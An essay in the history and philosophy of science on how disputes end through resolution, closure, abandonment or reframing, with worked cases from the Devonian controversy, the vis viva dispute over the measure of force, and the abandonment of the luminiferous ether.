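# Scientific disputes that ended by exhaustion, reframing or loss of interest

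## How a scientific dispute can end without a verdict

A scientific controversy is a public disagreement among scientists in which a substantial part of the field finds merit on each side. Many controversies end in a verdict, meaning that evidence or argument answers the original question and most of the field accepts the answer. For example, geologists argued for about half a century over whether continents move, and by the end of the 1960s measurements from the sea floor had persuaded nearly all of them that continents do.

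Other controversies stop while the question is still open. The participants may split it into smaller questions, replace it with a different one, find that they can work without an answer, or turn to something else. Physics, biology and psychology have all had disputes that stopped in one of these ways, and people now ask whether arguments about the risks of artificial intelligence are stopping in the same way.

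The definition of a controversy given above comes from the philosopher of science Ernan McMullin, who wrote one of the theoretical chapters in Engelhardt and Caplan (1987), *Scientific controversies*. Most of that book concerns public disputes, such as those over the supposed cancer drug Laetrile and over nuclear power. Vallverdú (2005), in *¿Cómo finalizan las controversias?*, summarises McMullin's chapter and highlights his view that a controversy is a historical event with a place and a date, not just an abstract relation between a hypothesis and the evidence. It exists only as long as enough scientists think that both sides have a case. If they stop thinking so, or stop arguing, the controversy is over, whether or not anyone has learned the answer.

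Francis Bacon and René Descartes would have found it odd for a scientific dispute to end without a verdict. On their view, as Nudler (2018) describes it in *Controversy spaces*, science involves only an inquirer and nature. Disputes are unnecessary because the inquirer either has enough information to settle the question or should gather more. Many sociologists of science hold nearly the opposite view, that disputes end through negotiation and that power, prestige and authority strongly influence the outcome. Nudler puts real disputes on a continuum between these two views. He places the disputes over continental drift and the ether, the medium that physicists once supposed light needed, near the rational end, and the quarrel between behaviorism and psychoanalysis nearer the other.

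Scientists can argue rationally throughout a dispute and still drop the question without answering it, because dropping it may be the sensible thing to do.

### McMullin's three endings and Beauchamp's five

McMullin sorted the endings of scientific disputes by their cause. In a *resolution*, the participants come to agree on the merits. In a *closure*, something other than evidence stops the dispute, such as a law, a budget or an official with the power to decide. In an *abandonment*, the participants stop pursuing it. He expected disputes of principle, which concern methods and what kinds of thing exist, to cause more trouble than disputes about facts.

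Vallverdú's history of saccharin, the first artificial sweetener, shows how fragile the closure of a dispute can be. In 1907 Harvey Wiley, the leading American toxicologist of the day, told President Theodore Roosevelt that saccharin was harmful. Roosevelt, whose doctor gave it to him daily, replied that anybody who thought so was an idiot, and Americans went on buying it. In Europe, governments that drew revenue from sugar banned saccharin, permitted it when sugar ran short in the First World War, banned it again afterwards and permitted it again in the Second. Sugar supplies drove these reversals more than toxicology did. The scientific question remained open in 1977, when American regulators took it up again, and the controversy lasted until 2000.

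Vallverdú's example of abandonment is the quarrel between the anatomists Santiago Ramón y Cajal and Camillo Golgi, which lapsed when the two men died. Cajal held that nerve cells are separate units, while Golgi held that they form a continuous net. The example is awkward because the scientific question was not abandoned. In the 1950s, electron microscopes showed gaps between the cells, much as Cajal had maintained.

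Abandonment also covers two situations, *exhaustion* and *loss of interest*. In exhaustion, people have worked on a question for a long time, and further work no longer changes either side's view. In loss of interest, people come to see other questions as more worth pursuing, as happened among biologists who had argued over how often a particular cause operates in evolution. A question dropped through loss of interest may have been answerable.

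The philosopher Tom Beauchamp (1987) was concerned mainly with moral problems in *Ethical theory and the problem of closure*. He complained that the word "closure" does not distinguish disputes that are finally resolved from those that end without reaching resolution or truth. He identified five senses of the word, which Vallverdú lists as sound argument, consensus, procedure, natural death and negotiation.

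Sound argument is what McMullin calls resolution, and continental drift will be the example. Vallverdú adds a degenerate form of it, closure by mimicry, in which one body adopts another's finding without checking it. After the US Food and Drug Administration banned the sweetener cyclamate in 1969, the Swedish and Finnish authorities took about three days to start preparing their own bans, without running any tests first.

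Scientists can reach a consensus without a decisive argument if they accept that the results they have are good enough to end the dispute. Molecular biologists did this in 1975 at a conference at Asilomar, in California, where they agreed on safety protocols for genetic modification. Their consensus included only the people at the conference. As Nudler recounts, ecologists later objected that the biologists had relied entirely on laboratory studies, and companies, campaigners and politicians joined the dispute once farmers began to plant modified seed.

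Closure by procedure occurs when people complete a process they agreed on beforehand for ending the dispute. In 1974 the members of the American Psychiatric Association voted to uphold the removal of homosexuality from its manual of mental disorders. The vote settled what the manual would contain. Psychiatrists who had opposed the change learned how many colleagues disagreed with them, but the vote gave them no new evidence about whether homosexuality was a disorder.

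Natural death corresponds to McMullin's abandonment, and the biologists' loss of interest is an example. Vallverdú describes researchers moving on to new problems, often ones that grew out of the old dispute, and forgetting to settle the original one. In negotiation, the last on the list, the parties agree on an ending that suits their interests, and that ending remains arbitrary even when all of them are experts. In a *truce*, which is similar to negotiation, scientists who disagree keep working together and leave the question unanswered, often without saying so. Many physicists have such a truce about what quantum mechanics means.

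Beauchamp based a policy on the fifth of his senses of closure, which was negotiation if Vallverdú keeps the original order. Negotiation is a natural choice for public controversies, because a government has to license a drug or refuse it, and people who will never agree about the drug can still agree on a rule. But nobody has to decide by a given date what light travels through. When no decision is due, procedures and bargains are of little use, and a dispute can drift for decades before anyone notices that it has stopped.

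The word "closure" is still confusing because Beauchamp applies it to every ending, while McMullin applies it only to endings imposed by authority, money or the like. McMullin's narrower use is clearer, with "ending" as the general term.

### Replacing the question

Neither list has a separate category for disputes that end because people change the question. The sociologists Pinch and Bijker proposed one in *The social construction of facts and artefacts* (1984), with an example from the history of the bicycle.

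*The Social Construction*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Missouri–St. Louis, describes how the air-filled tyre won acceptance. Dunlop offered it as the best cure for vibration. Few people liked it, because it was ugly and impractical and gave engineers trouble, and sport cyclists did not mind vibration anyway. But air tyres turned out to be faster, which won over the sport cyclists, who cared about speed. By the end of the 1890s everyone took the air tyre for granted, and nobody ever had to decide whether vibration was bad enough to justify it. Pinch and Bijker called this closure by redefining the problem. They also described rhetorical closure, in which somebody simply declares the problem solved, for example in an advertisement for a safer bicycle.

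If every group of riders is content with a tyre, there is little left to be right or wrong about. A theory is different, because scientists can all be content with a new question while the old one still has an answer that none of them knows.

Early in the same paper, Pinch and Bijker briefly mention a second case, closer to science, about how far new technology depends on pure research. The US Defense Department funded a study, Project Hindsight, whose researchers found that most technological growth came from mission-oriented projects and engineering. The National Science Foundation, which pays for basic research, funded a reply, Project TRACES, whose researchers found that most technological development stemmed from basic research. Each study's findings suited its sponsor, and critics found both studies short on rigour. Pinch and Bijker concluded that the researchers had asked the wrong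 question by treating science and technology as two well-defined blocks. They preferred to ask how scientists and engineers draw on each other's work in particular instances.

That is probably a better question, and historians can make progress on it. But it is less useful to an official who has to divide a budget between laboratories and engineering projects and wants a number, or at least a direction. The official's question was crude, but it still mattered after scholars stopped asking it.

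In a *reframing*, people replace the disputed question with one or more different ones. If none of the original disagreement remains, the reframing is a *dissolution*. The clearest candidates are verbal disputes, which exist only because the parties use a word differently. Vallverdú doubts that redefinition helps outside limited and very specialised controversies. That seems too pessimistic, because physicists and biologists have often changed the question in disputes that spanned their fields.

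### Dewey on questions people get over

In a 1909 lecture, *The influence of Darwin on philosophy*, the American philosopher John Dewey argued that intellectual progress usually comes about through "sheer abandonment of questions together with both of the alternatives they assume". "We do not solve them: we get over them," he said. In his view, people's concerns shift, and they lose interest in the old questions and take up new ones.

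Dewey's main example was the argument over whether design or chance explains the living world. For a long time the fit between an organ such as the eye and its task had been the best evidence for a designer. Natural selection explained the fit without a planner, through constant variation and the elimination of harmful variants. The botanist Asa Gray tried to keep both ideas by suggesting that the stream of variations was itself intended. Darwin replied that nobody supposes pigeons vary for the sake of the breeder who wants a pouter, so there is no reason to suppose it of the variations that lead to wild species. Yet Darwin could not believe that blind chance had produced the universe as a whole, and he concluded that the question was insoluble.

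Dewey observed that a problem may be insoluble either because it is too hard for human intelligence or because it rests on assumptions that make it meaningless. He put the question of design versus chance firmly in the second class.

The obvious objection is that a question may still have an answer after people drop it, since their loss of interest doesn't change the subject matter. Nerve cells were separate while Cajal and Golgi argued about them, and would have been separate even if every anatomist had lost interest. Dewey can reply that the question in his own example is meaningless and so has no answer to lose. But that reply depends on a premise he asks his audience to admit, that the only verifiable or fruitful object of knowledge is a particular set of changes and their consequences. Someone who believes in design will not admit it. Dewey also omits a third reason, common in science,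 which is that the question makes sense and is within human reach, but nobody yet has the instrument or the data to answer it.

Even the example fits the claim only in part. Darwin answered the half of the question about organisms when he showed how adaptation can arise without a designer. He gave up on the half about the universe, which many scientists also left alone. Dewey counted no cases, so his "usually" rests on little beyond this example and his general sense of history. He did see that such questions can come back. In the same lecture, fifty years after the *Origin of Species*, he complained that philosophers who claimed access to a reality beyond the reach of science were enjoying a revival.

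### The Devonian controversy: both sides wrong, question answered

A disputed question can be answered even if both of the competing positions fail. This happened in the 1830s in an argument about the rocks of Devon, in south-west England. Martin Rudwick reconstructed the argument from letters and papers, often day by day, in *The Great Devonian Controversy* (1985).

In 1834 Henry De la Beche, who was surveying Devon, reported fossil plants from deep within its greywacke, a dark, contorted rock that geologists thought was very old. Roderick Murchison, a wealthy former soldier who dated strata by their fossils, had never seen these rocks but announced that De la Beche had blundered. The plants looked like those of the Coal Measures, the much younger beds that hold Britain's coal. Murchison therefore argued that the plant beds must lie on top of the greywacke, with an *unconformity* between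 them, a break where a long stretch of time had left no rock. The dispute also mattered commercially, because if coal plants could occur in the oldest strata, coal might too, and people would pay to drill for it.

Fieldwork then weakened both men's positions. In 1836 Murchison and the Cambridge geologist Adam Sedgwick went to Devon and found that the plant beds did lie on top. De la Beche conceded the mistake but insisted that there was no unconformity. Murchison and Sedgwick could not find one, and by 1838 Sedgwick had admitted there was none. Ross (1997), in a review of *The Great Devonian Controversy*, points out that by then no existing theory fitted the facts. If the layers ran on without a break, either the plants were far older than any others of their kind or the rock beneath them was far younger than it looked.

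In 1839 Murchison proposed that the rock beneath was younger and belonged to an unrecognised period between the Coal Measures and the Silurian, his own system of ancient strata. He took the rock to be the same age as the Old Red Sandstone found elsewhere in Britain. He and Sedgwick named the period the Devonian. Murchison had to give up his unconformity and accept De la Beche's argument that rocks of the same age can hold different fossils in different places.

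The proposal nearly collapsed within months. On a tour of the Rhineland, Murchison reclassified most of the old greywacke there as Devonian, then had to return much of it to the Silurian because of the fossils. Sedgwick lost faith in the idea. William Lonsdale and other fossil specialists rescued it by establishing that there was a distinct group of fossils intermediate between the two known ones, according to the University of Virginia's *Devonian Controversy*, a teaching account that draws on Rudwick. Murchison later found further evidence in Russia, and by the early 1840s geologists had adopted the term "Devonian", which they still use.

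Rudwick compares the outcome to a treaty that "incorporated the nonnegotiable positions of both sides", and stresses that its content was new to everyone. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, who reviewed the book in The New York Review of Books in 1986, called it a masterpiece but rejected this conclusion, arguing that Murchison won outright. Gould thought the real issue was how to date rocks at all. Murchison relied on fossils, which De la Beche was ready to set aside, and fossils became the foundation of the geological time scale. Gould counts the age of the plants as Murchison's one error. That may be too harsh, because in Ross's account the beds at the top did belong with the Coal Measures, and Murchison was wrong only about the rock underneath.

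Much of this disagreement goes away once the age of the Devon strata is separated from the method of dating them. On the age, neither starting position survived. On the method, Murchison was mostly right, though De la Beche was right that local conditions matter. Nearly all geologists accepted the answers to both questions, so the case counts as a verdict even though neither man won outright. The comparison with a treaty fits the concessions, but the result lasted because Devonian fossils were also found in regions outside the dispute.

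The geologists departed from Dewey's pattern by abandoning both alternatives but keeping the question of the rock's age. Most of the rock in Devon was neither Silurian nor Coal Measures, but that question still had a correct answer. If they had dropped it too, they would not have found the answer, and landowners would have gone on paying for shafts in rock that held no coal.

### Three questions to ask of any ending

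The first step in studying a dispute that has stopped is to establish whether the participants answered the original question, split it or dropped it. This means finding the question as people worded it at the time, because surviving participants tend to tell a neater story later. In the 1839 paper, Murchison wrote that he had missed the solution because he had relied too heavily on the character of the rocks and too little on fossils. According to the University of Virginia account, this was a complete rewriting of what had happened.

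The next question is what knowledge people gained or lost. Gains are easy to see because they fill the later textbooks, but losses are harder to find. They can include an answer that was within reach when people left, a method that nobody practises any longer, or a practical question, like the official's about the research budget, that the replacement does not address.

Finally, a dispute that ended without a verdict may return, for several reasons. A ruler's decision lasts only as long as the reasons for it, and saccharin's legal status changed with the price of sugar. The agreement at Asilomar broke down when people with other concerns got involved. A new instrument made it possible to answer Cajal and Golgi's question afresh. A question may also return because people never stopped caring about it and the question that replaced it didn't address it.

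## The eighteenth-century dispute over the measure of force

In 1686, Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz attacked the followers of René Descartes over how to measure the force of a moving body. The dispute divided mathematicians for more than half a century, and historians long treated it as purely verbal. Both sides agreed that a moving body has a force, which it can use up by climbing, compressing a spring or pushing something else along. The Cartesians measured this force by the body's mass times its speed, while Leibniz used mass times speed squared. If the speed doubles, the force doubles on the first view and quadruples on the second.

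Descartes based his measure on theology. He held that God, who never changes, keeps the same amount of motion in the world as he put there at the creation. Descartes calculated this amount by multiplying each body's size (he had no clear concept of mass) by its speed and adding up the results, regardless of direction. Leibniz agreed that something stays the same through every change, but denied that it was the amount of motion as Descartes calculated it.

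### Leibniz's argument and Catelan's reply

Shimony's *Leibniz and the vis viva controversy* sets out the argument Leibniz made in 1686. Leibniz assumed, expecting any Cartesian to agree, that a falling body gains exactly the force needed to lift it back to where it started, and that lifting 1 pound by 4 yards takes the same force as lifting 4 pounds by 1 yard. So a 1-pound body that falls 4 yards must land with the same force as a 4-pound body that falls 1 yard. By Galileo's law of fall, the light body lands twice as fast. If the speeds are 2 and 1, mass times speed is 2 for the light body and 4 for the heavy one, so it cannot measure a force that is equal in both. Mass times speed squared is 4 for each. Leibniz named this quantity *vis viva*, Latin for "living force", in 1695, and historians call the quarrel the vis viva dispute.

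A French Cartesian, the abbé Catelan, replied within months that Leibniz had left out time. According to Le Ru (2021), in *Les forces vives de la formation de l'esprit scientifique*, Catelan argued that a force needs twice the time to produce an effect that grows with the square of the speed. In equal times, he said, the effect grows only with the speed. This objection contains most of the solution to the dispute, and Leibniz's opponents were still making it fifty years later.

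### Balls dropped into clay

In the 1720s experimenters tried to settle the dispute. Giovanni Poleni, an Italian, dropped globes of equal size but different weight into tallow, wax or clay. He chose heights inversely proportional to the weights, so that a globe three times as heavy fell a third as far. The globes made equal dents. Because the height of a fall is proportional to the square of the final speed, they had landed with equal values of mass times speed squared but unequal values of mass times speed. Pemberton described the test for English readers in *A Letter to Dr. Mead* (1722).

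Willem 's Gravesande, a professor at Leiden, built a machine for dropping brass balls of different mass into a box of clay. He reasoned that balls leaving equal imprints had struck with equal force, according to the University of Flensburg's *Apparatus for comparison of acting forces on free falling bodies*, which describes a modern replica. In an essay of 1722 he concluded that force is proportional to mass times the square of the speed. He was usually loyal to Newton's English school, as the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *'sGravesande, Willem Jacob* (2008) notes, and one of its members, Samuel Clarke, attacked him in 1728 for breaking with it.

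Émilie du Châtelet, who later translated Newton into French, took up the experiments in her 1740 textbook, *Foundations of Physics*. She defended Leibniz's measure but admitted that results with soft materials always involved some confusion, and she rested her case mainly on collisions between hard bodies. She used another of 's Gravesande's clay experiments to answer an objection. If two soft bodies meet head on with speeds inversely proportional to their masses, both stop, but on Leibniz's measure the faster one has more force, so it seems it should push the other back.

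's Gravesande had hung up a ball of firm clay and struck it with two copper balls, one of mass 3 and speed 1, the other of mass 1 and speed 3. When they struck separately, the light, fast ball made a much bigger dent. When they struck at the same moment from opposite sides, the clay did not move and both balls stopped. Du Châtelet explained that the balls had used up their unequal forces in squeezing the clay. Her explanation works, but the experiment supports both measures. The clay stayed still because the balls had equal mass times speed, and the separate dents differed because the balls had unequal mass times speed squared.

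### Stopping time and stopping distance

A modern example shows how the two measures are related. A 1-kilogram body moves at 1 metre per second against a steady force of 1 newton. It loses 1 metre per second of speed every second, so it stops after 1 second. Its average speed is 0.5 metres per second, so it travels 0.5 metres. If it starts at 2 metres per second, it takes 2 seconds to stop, averages 1 metre per second and travels 2 metres.

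Doubling the speed has doubled the stopping time and quadrupled the stopping distance. In general, the opposing force times the stopping time equals mass times speed, and the opposing force times the stopping distance equals half of mass times speed squared. Each side was right about a different effect. The clay experiments supported Leibniz because they measured the depth of the dent, which is a distance. If the clay resists evenly, a ball that lands twice as fast goes four times as deep, but it also takes twice as long to stop, which was Catelan's point.

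Du Châtelet's argument with Jean-Jacques Dortous de Mairan, who had published a memoir against Leibniz's measure in 1728, shows how little separated the two sides on this point. They agreed about where a body thrown upwards was at every moment, but disagreed about which distances measured its force. Without gravity, the body in Mairan's example would climb 4 units in the first second, but it climbs only 3. At its reduced speed it would climb 2 units in the next second, but it climbs only 1 and stops. Mairan added up the shortfalls, 1 and 1, and got 2, which is proportional to the speed. Du Châtelet added up the distances the body climbed, 3 and 1, and got 4, which is proportional to the square of the speed. She said that distances the body did not cover could not measure anything, and that Mairan had made the best of a bad cause. He replied condescendingly in print and accused her of plagiarism.

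### What the collisions settled

Part of the dispute was about physics rather than words. Suppose two equal lumps of clay, each of 1 kilogram and moving at 1 metre per second, meet head on, stick together and stop. Descartes's total, which ignores direction and which he said God keeps constant, falls from 2 to 0. If motion to the left counts as negative, the total is 0 before and after the collision. Physicists now call this directed quantity momentum, and it does stay the same. Mass times speed squared, like Descartes's total, falls from 2 to 0, at least in the visible motion.

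Christiaan Huygens, Christopher Wren and John Wallis worked out the rules of collision in the 1660s, so the evidence against Descartes's total was in print before Leibniz attacked it. Many of the later experiments also counted against that total. The English physician James Jurin had promised to become a disciple of anyone who could show him a doubled speed producing a quadrupled effect in the same time, and du Châtelet thought she had found such a case. A ball of mass 1 and speed 2 simultaneously strikes two balls of mass 2, each at 60 degrees to its path. The first ball stops, and the other two each move off at speed 1. She argued that each of these two now has a force of 2 on either measure, so the first ball must have had a force of 4, the square of its speed.

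Her sum ignores direction, as Descartes's did. The sideways motions of the two balls cancel, and at 60 degrees only half of each ball's motion is forwards, so the forward total is 2, the same as the first ball's. The experiment refutes the view that mass times speed is conserved regardless of direction, but it is not evidence against the conservation of momentum.

In essays of the 1690s, which stayed unpublished until the nineteenth century, Leibniz accepted that momentum is conserved as well as vis viva. He also explained why vis viva seems to disappear in soft collisions. If a soft body of mass 3 and speed 2 meets one of mass 2 and speed 3 head-on, both stop, although one has a vis viva of 12 and the other 18. Leibniz wrote that the missing 30 units pass into the small parts of the bodies and are not lost to the universe. This was an empirical claim, but nobody could test it in his lifetime.

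Leibniz preferred vis viva to momentum for reasons that Shimony calls metaphysical. Momentum can add up to zero while everything is moving fast, so a world that preserved only momentum might run down like the lumps of clay, and God would have to restart it. Newton had similarly concluded, as du Châtelet told her readers, that motion was constantly diminishing and that God would one day need to form the system anew. She thought Leibniz's measure had the merit of making such miracles unnecessary.

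### D'Alembert's judgement of 1743

The mathematician Jean le Rond d'Alembert dismissed the quarrel in the preface to his *Traité de dynamique* (1743). He argued that people have a clear idea of force only as a name for a moving body's effect in overcoming or resisting obstacles. If an obstacle stops the body instantly, as in a balance, mass times speed gives the right measure. If obstacles stop it gradually, mass times speed squared works, and he saw no harm in using different measures for the two cases. He slightly preferred a method that gave mass times speed in both, but left everyone free to choose. He considered any remaining disagreement either futile metaphysics or a dispute about words, which he thought even less worthy of philosophers. He pointed out that supporters and opponents of vis viva get the same answer when they correctly solve the same problem in mechanics.

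D'Alembert gave the explanation in terms of time and distance only in his second edition, in 1758, after Roger Boscovich had published it. Still, many later writers credited d'Alembert with ending the dispute. Whewell, the nineteenth-century historian of science, thought d'Alembert had described the dispute correctly, and the physicist Ernst Mach dated its end to 1743.

Thomas Hankins, Larry Laudan and Carolyn Iltis challenged this account between 1965 and 1970. Joseph-Louis Lagrange was still discussing vis viva in 1788, at the start of the section on dynamics in his treatise on mechanics. In *活力論争を解消する18世紀の試み* (2012), a study of eighteenth-century attempts to dissolve the dispute, Ariga takes it as established that d'Alembert's book did not end it. He argues that it ended because d'Alembert, Pierre-Louis de Maupertuis and Leonhard Euler gave up the idea, shared by both sides, that a moving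 body has a force in it. In *De la force de percussion* (1745), Euler reasoned that if "force" names only what can change a body's state, then the inertia by which a body keeps moving is not properly a force. On that usage, it makes no sense to ask how much force a moving body has.

Ariga's explanation of why the dispute ended seems better than the usual one, that people noticed both measures were valid, since Leibniz had noticed this by the 1690s and kept arguing.

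### Chalmers's test for verbal disputes

In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers proposes a way to check a diagnosis like d'Alembert's. He illustrates verbal disputes with an example from William James, in which a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. The onlookers agree on how the man and the squirrel move, but argue about whether the man goes round the squirrel.

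The test is to ban the disputed word and have the parties try to state some part of their disagreement without it. If they can, and the new disagreement is not itself verbal, the original dispute was at least partly about something else. If they cannot, it was probably verbal. The online essay *Taboo Your Words* recommends a similar exercise that also bans synonyms, which is sensible here because the parties could easily replace "living force" with "power".

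Desaguliers, one of the participants, nearly ran the test himself. In the title of *An Account of Some Experiments* (1722), he stated that the force of moving bodies is proportional to their velocities, then added "Or rather that the Momentum of Moving Bodies" is found by multiplying mass by velocity. If "momentum" is just the name of that product, a follower of Leibniz can accept the second claim.

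If the word "force" is banned, Mairan and du Châtelet have nothing left to dispute about the body thrown upwards. But a strict follower of Descartes and a follower of Leibniz can still disagree about whether the total of mass times speed, regardless of direction, is the same after every collision, a question that was settled against Descartes. They can also disagree about whether the motion of the clay lumps survives in their small parts. Chalmers holds that a dispute is verbal only relative to particular parties and what they already agree on. That fits this case well, since D'Alembert was right that the quarrel was verbal for some of the people in it but wrong about others.

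It is harder to say what remains of the question of which quantity is more basic, which Le Ru thinks was the real subject of the dispute. D'Alembert had a stake in it, because he wanted to derive the conservation of vis viva from a principle of his own. "Basic" may be as unclear as "force", and Chalmers would ban that word too. A practical difference remains even without it. According to *The wedge and the vis viva controversy*, methods based on velocities and methods based on displacements were not equally good at calculating how much advantage a wedge gives. D'Alembert's two mathematicians will agree if both reach the right answer, but one of them may not reach it.

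Chalmers presents the test as a rule of thumb because it relies on people recognising a clear verbal dispute when they see one. It can also fail when the banned word is the only one available. If a language's only moral term were "good", speakers who gave it up could not state their moral disagreements, even if those disagreements were real. He thinks such cases are rare. Cohnitz notes that other philosophers deny that verbal disputes are always easy to detect or that drawing distinctions always resolves them.

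Another difficulty in applying the test to the past is that a disagreement can pass it and still be impossible to settle at the time. A physicist in 1743 could have asked, without using the word "force", where the motion of the clay lumps goes, but had no way to find out. The question about the measure of force dissolved once physicists stopped treating force as something inside moving bodies. The question about the clay came back in the nineteenth century, when physicists measured the heat that such collisions produce and found that it accounts for the motion that disappears. By then they were calling half of mass times speed squared "kinetic energy".

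## How physics dropped the luminiferous ether

For most of the nineteenth century, physicists thought of light as a wave in a medium they called the luminiferous ("light-bearing") ether. Sound travels through air and ripples travel through water, so light seemed to need a medium too. Because starlight reaches the Earth, that medium had to fill all of space. After James Clerk Maxwell worked out in the 1860s that light is an electric and magnetic wave, physicists thought the ether carried electric and magnetic forces as well.

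Unlike the force that Leibniz and the Cartesians had argued about, which nobody could observe apart from its effects, the ether was supposed to be a thing with its own state of motion, so physicists could ask how fast the Earth moves through it. They tried to measure that speed, failed, and eventually stopped asking what it was.

### Why there should have been a wind

Astronomers had evidence that the ether did not travel with the Earth. Over a year the stars appear to shift slightly back and forth, because the Earth's motion changes the angle at which their light arrives, much as vertical rain seems to slant towards a runner. This effect, called aberration, is easy to explain if the Earth passes through the ether without disturbing it. Augustin Fresnel assumed this early in the nineteenth century, and added that water and other transparent bodies carry light along at a fraction of their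 own speed. Hippolyte Fizeau confirmed this second claim in 1851 by sending light through moving water.

If the ether is at rest while the Earth moves through it, an ether wind must flow past every laboratory. The American physicist Albert Michelson pointed out in *The Relative Motion of the Earth and the Luminiferous Ether* (1881) that the time light takes to travel between two points on the Earth's surface would then depend on the direction of travel.

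A boat on a wide river shows why. Suppose it travels at 5 kilometres an hour in still water and the river flows at 3. Going 8 kilometres upstream takes 4 hours, at a net speed of 2, and returning takes 1 hour, at a net speed of 8, for a total of 5 hours. To go 8 kilometres straight across, the boat has to point partly upstream, which reduces its crossing speed to 4, so the round trip takes 4 hours. In still water, either round trip would take 3.2 hours.

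For light, the difference between the two paths is tiny. Let *D* be the distance to a mirror, *V* the speed of light and *v* the speed of the Earth. Light that travels along the Earth's line of motion takes *D*/(*V* − *v*) one way and *D*/(*V* + *v*) the other, so it covers about 2*D*(1 + *v*²/*V*²) in total. Light that travels crosswise covers about 2*D*(1 + *v*²/2*V*²), so the two paths differ by about *Dv*²/*V*². Turning the apparatus by 90 degrees swaps the paths, so the difference changes by 2*Dv*²/*V*².

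### What Michelson and Morley saw

Michelson's instrument split a beam of light in two, sent the halves along perpendicular paths and brought them back together. The recombined beams formed a row of bright and dark bands, called interference fringes, which shift by one fringe if one path grows by a wavelength. His first attempt, in 1881, was inconclusive. He had overlooked the ether wind's effect on the crosswise beam, which halves the expected shift to about 0.04 of a fringe. The instrument was also so sensitive to vibration that in the city he could see the fringes only for brief intervals, even at two in the morning.

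In *On the Relative Motion of the Earth and the Luminiferous Ether* (1887), Michelson and Morley described a better version of the experiment. They mounted the mirrors on a stone slab 1.5 metres square, floated it on mercury, and reflected the light back and forth until each path was about 11 metres long, or 20 million wavelengths of yellow light. The Earth's orbital speed, *v*, is about one ten-thousandth of the speed of light, *V*, so *v*²/*V*² is one hundred-millionth. The expected shift was therefore twice 20 million divided by 100 million, or 0.4 of a fringe.

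Michelson and Morley let the slab turn once every six minutes and read the position of the interference fringes at sixteen points on the circle, at noon and in the early evening, on several days in July. The shift was certainly less than a twentieth of the expected amount and probably less than a fortieth. Because the shift depends on the square of the ether wind's speed, that speed was probably less than a sixth of the Earth's orbital speed.

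Michelson and Morley saw one way their result could be a coincidence. The solar system also moves, and its motion might have cancelled the Earth's motion around the Sun in July. They thought this unlikely but planned to repeat the experiment every three months. They never did, but other physicists later ran it at different times of year.

### Which ether theories failed

Michelson and Morley concluded that they had refuted Fresnel's explanation of aberration. The main alternative was George Stokes's theory that the Earth drags the nearby ether with it, so that there is no ether wind at the surface. But the Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz had already shown that Stokes's assumptions about the ether's flow contradicted each other.

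Lorentz kept the stationary ether but changed his assumptions about matter. In 1892 he proposed, as George FitzGerald had in 1889, that bodies shrink slightly in the direction in which they move through the ether. In the boat example, the boat now stands for a light signal and the river for an ether wind at three-fifths of the speed of light. The Earth's wind would be far weaker, but the arithmetic works the same way. If the laboratory shrinks to 0.8 of its length along the wind, the course in that direction is 6.4 kilometres long. With the boat's numbers, light then travels out and back in 4 hours, the same as crosswise, so turning the apparatus makes no difference.

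But 4 hours is still longer than the 3.2 hours light would take with no wind, so a change in the wind's speed should change the travel time. In 1932 Roy Kennedy and Edward Thorndike looked for this change with an instrument whose paths had unequal lengths, and found none. Shrinking alone therefore also fails. Lorentz's finished theory fits the result because it also includes the slowing of moving clocks, which here run at 0.8 of their normal rate and so record the 4 hours as 3.2.

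Explaining one-way trips takes a further step. In the shortened laboratory, light takes 3.2 hours against the wind and 0.8 hours with it, which slow clocks record as 2.56 and 0.64. Timing a one-way trip requires a clock at each end. If the experimenters set the clocks by light signals, assuming that light takes equally long in both directions, the upwind clock will be 0.96 hours behind the other. Both trips then appear to take 1.6 hours, as they would with no wind. Lorentz called the time on such clocks "local time".

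In general, if the laboratory moves at speed *v* and light at speed *c*, its instruments measure

*x*′ = γ(*x* − *vt*) and *t*′ = γ(*t* − *vx*/*c*²), where γ = 1/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²),

instead of the true position *x* and time *t*. Physicists call a law *Lorentz invariant* if it keeps its form when *x*′ and *t*′ replace *x* and *t*. Bradley (2019), in *The Non-Equivalence of Einstein and Lorentz*, separates the mathematics from the physics. Lorentz could prove that Maxwell's equations have this property. He had to assume that matter behaves accordingly when it moves, which requires every law of nature, including those that hold solid bodies together, to be Lorentz invariant too. He accepted that moving clocks really show local time only after 1905, though Henri Poincaré had suggested it earlier.

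With that addition, Lorentz's theory predicts the same results as Einstein's special relativity in every experiment, so the two are *empirically equivalent* and no version of the Michelson-Morley experiment, however precise, can distinguish them.

### Einstein's argument that the ether was superfluous

Einstein derived these results from two postulates. One is that the laws of physics are the same for all observers in uniform motion. The other is that light in empty space travels at the same speed whatever the motion of its source. Einstein (1905) wrote in *On the Electrodynamics of Moving Bodies* that the ether "will prove to be superfluous" because his theory would not need an "absolutely stationary space" with special properties.

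The argument's premises are that the two postulates are enough for a consistent theory and that neither refers to a state of absolute rest. It follows that anyone who uses the theory can do without the ether. To conclude that there is no ether, one must add a principle such as Occam's razor, the advice not to believe in more than an explanation requires.

Other physicists, including Alfred Bucherer and Emil Cohn, had already suggested doing without the ether, according to the editors' notes to *Electrodynamics of Moving Bodies* in Einstein's collected papers. In 1902 Cohn thought it enough to assume that electromagnetic energy can spread through space without matter. Einstein did not simply generalise from Michelson and Morley's result, though many textbooks once claimed he did. In *Reassessing Lorentz's theory for the electrodynamics of moving bodies*, part of his 1995 dissertation, the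 historian Michel Janssen calls that story a myth and credits Gerald Holton with dispelling it in 1969.

Bradley adds, however, that the ether is superfluous in Einstein's theory but not in Lorentz's. The philosopher John Norton had suggested that the two theories are the same, except that Lorentz's has an unnecessary part that physicists can delete. Newton's theory of gravity does have such a part. Newton believed in absolute rest, but his laws work equally well without it. In Lorentz's theory, though, Maxwell's equations hold in their true form only for something at rest in the ether. If physicists drop this state of rest but keep Newton's space and time, the equations have no frame in which to hold. To reach Einstein's theory, physicists must also give up the idea that everyone agrees on whether events in different places are simultaneous.

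In Lorentz's theory, the ether even helps to explain why it cannot be detected, since its effect on moving matter makes rods shrink and clocks slow down. So something undetectable can still be necessary to a theory's explanations. Bradley describes Lorentz's theory in a modern language of spacetime that Lorentz did not have, but the point does not depend on that language.

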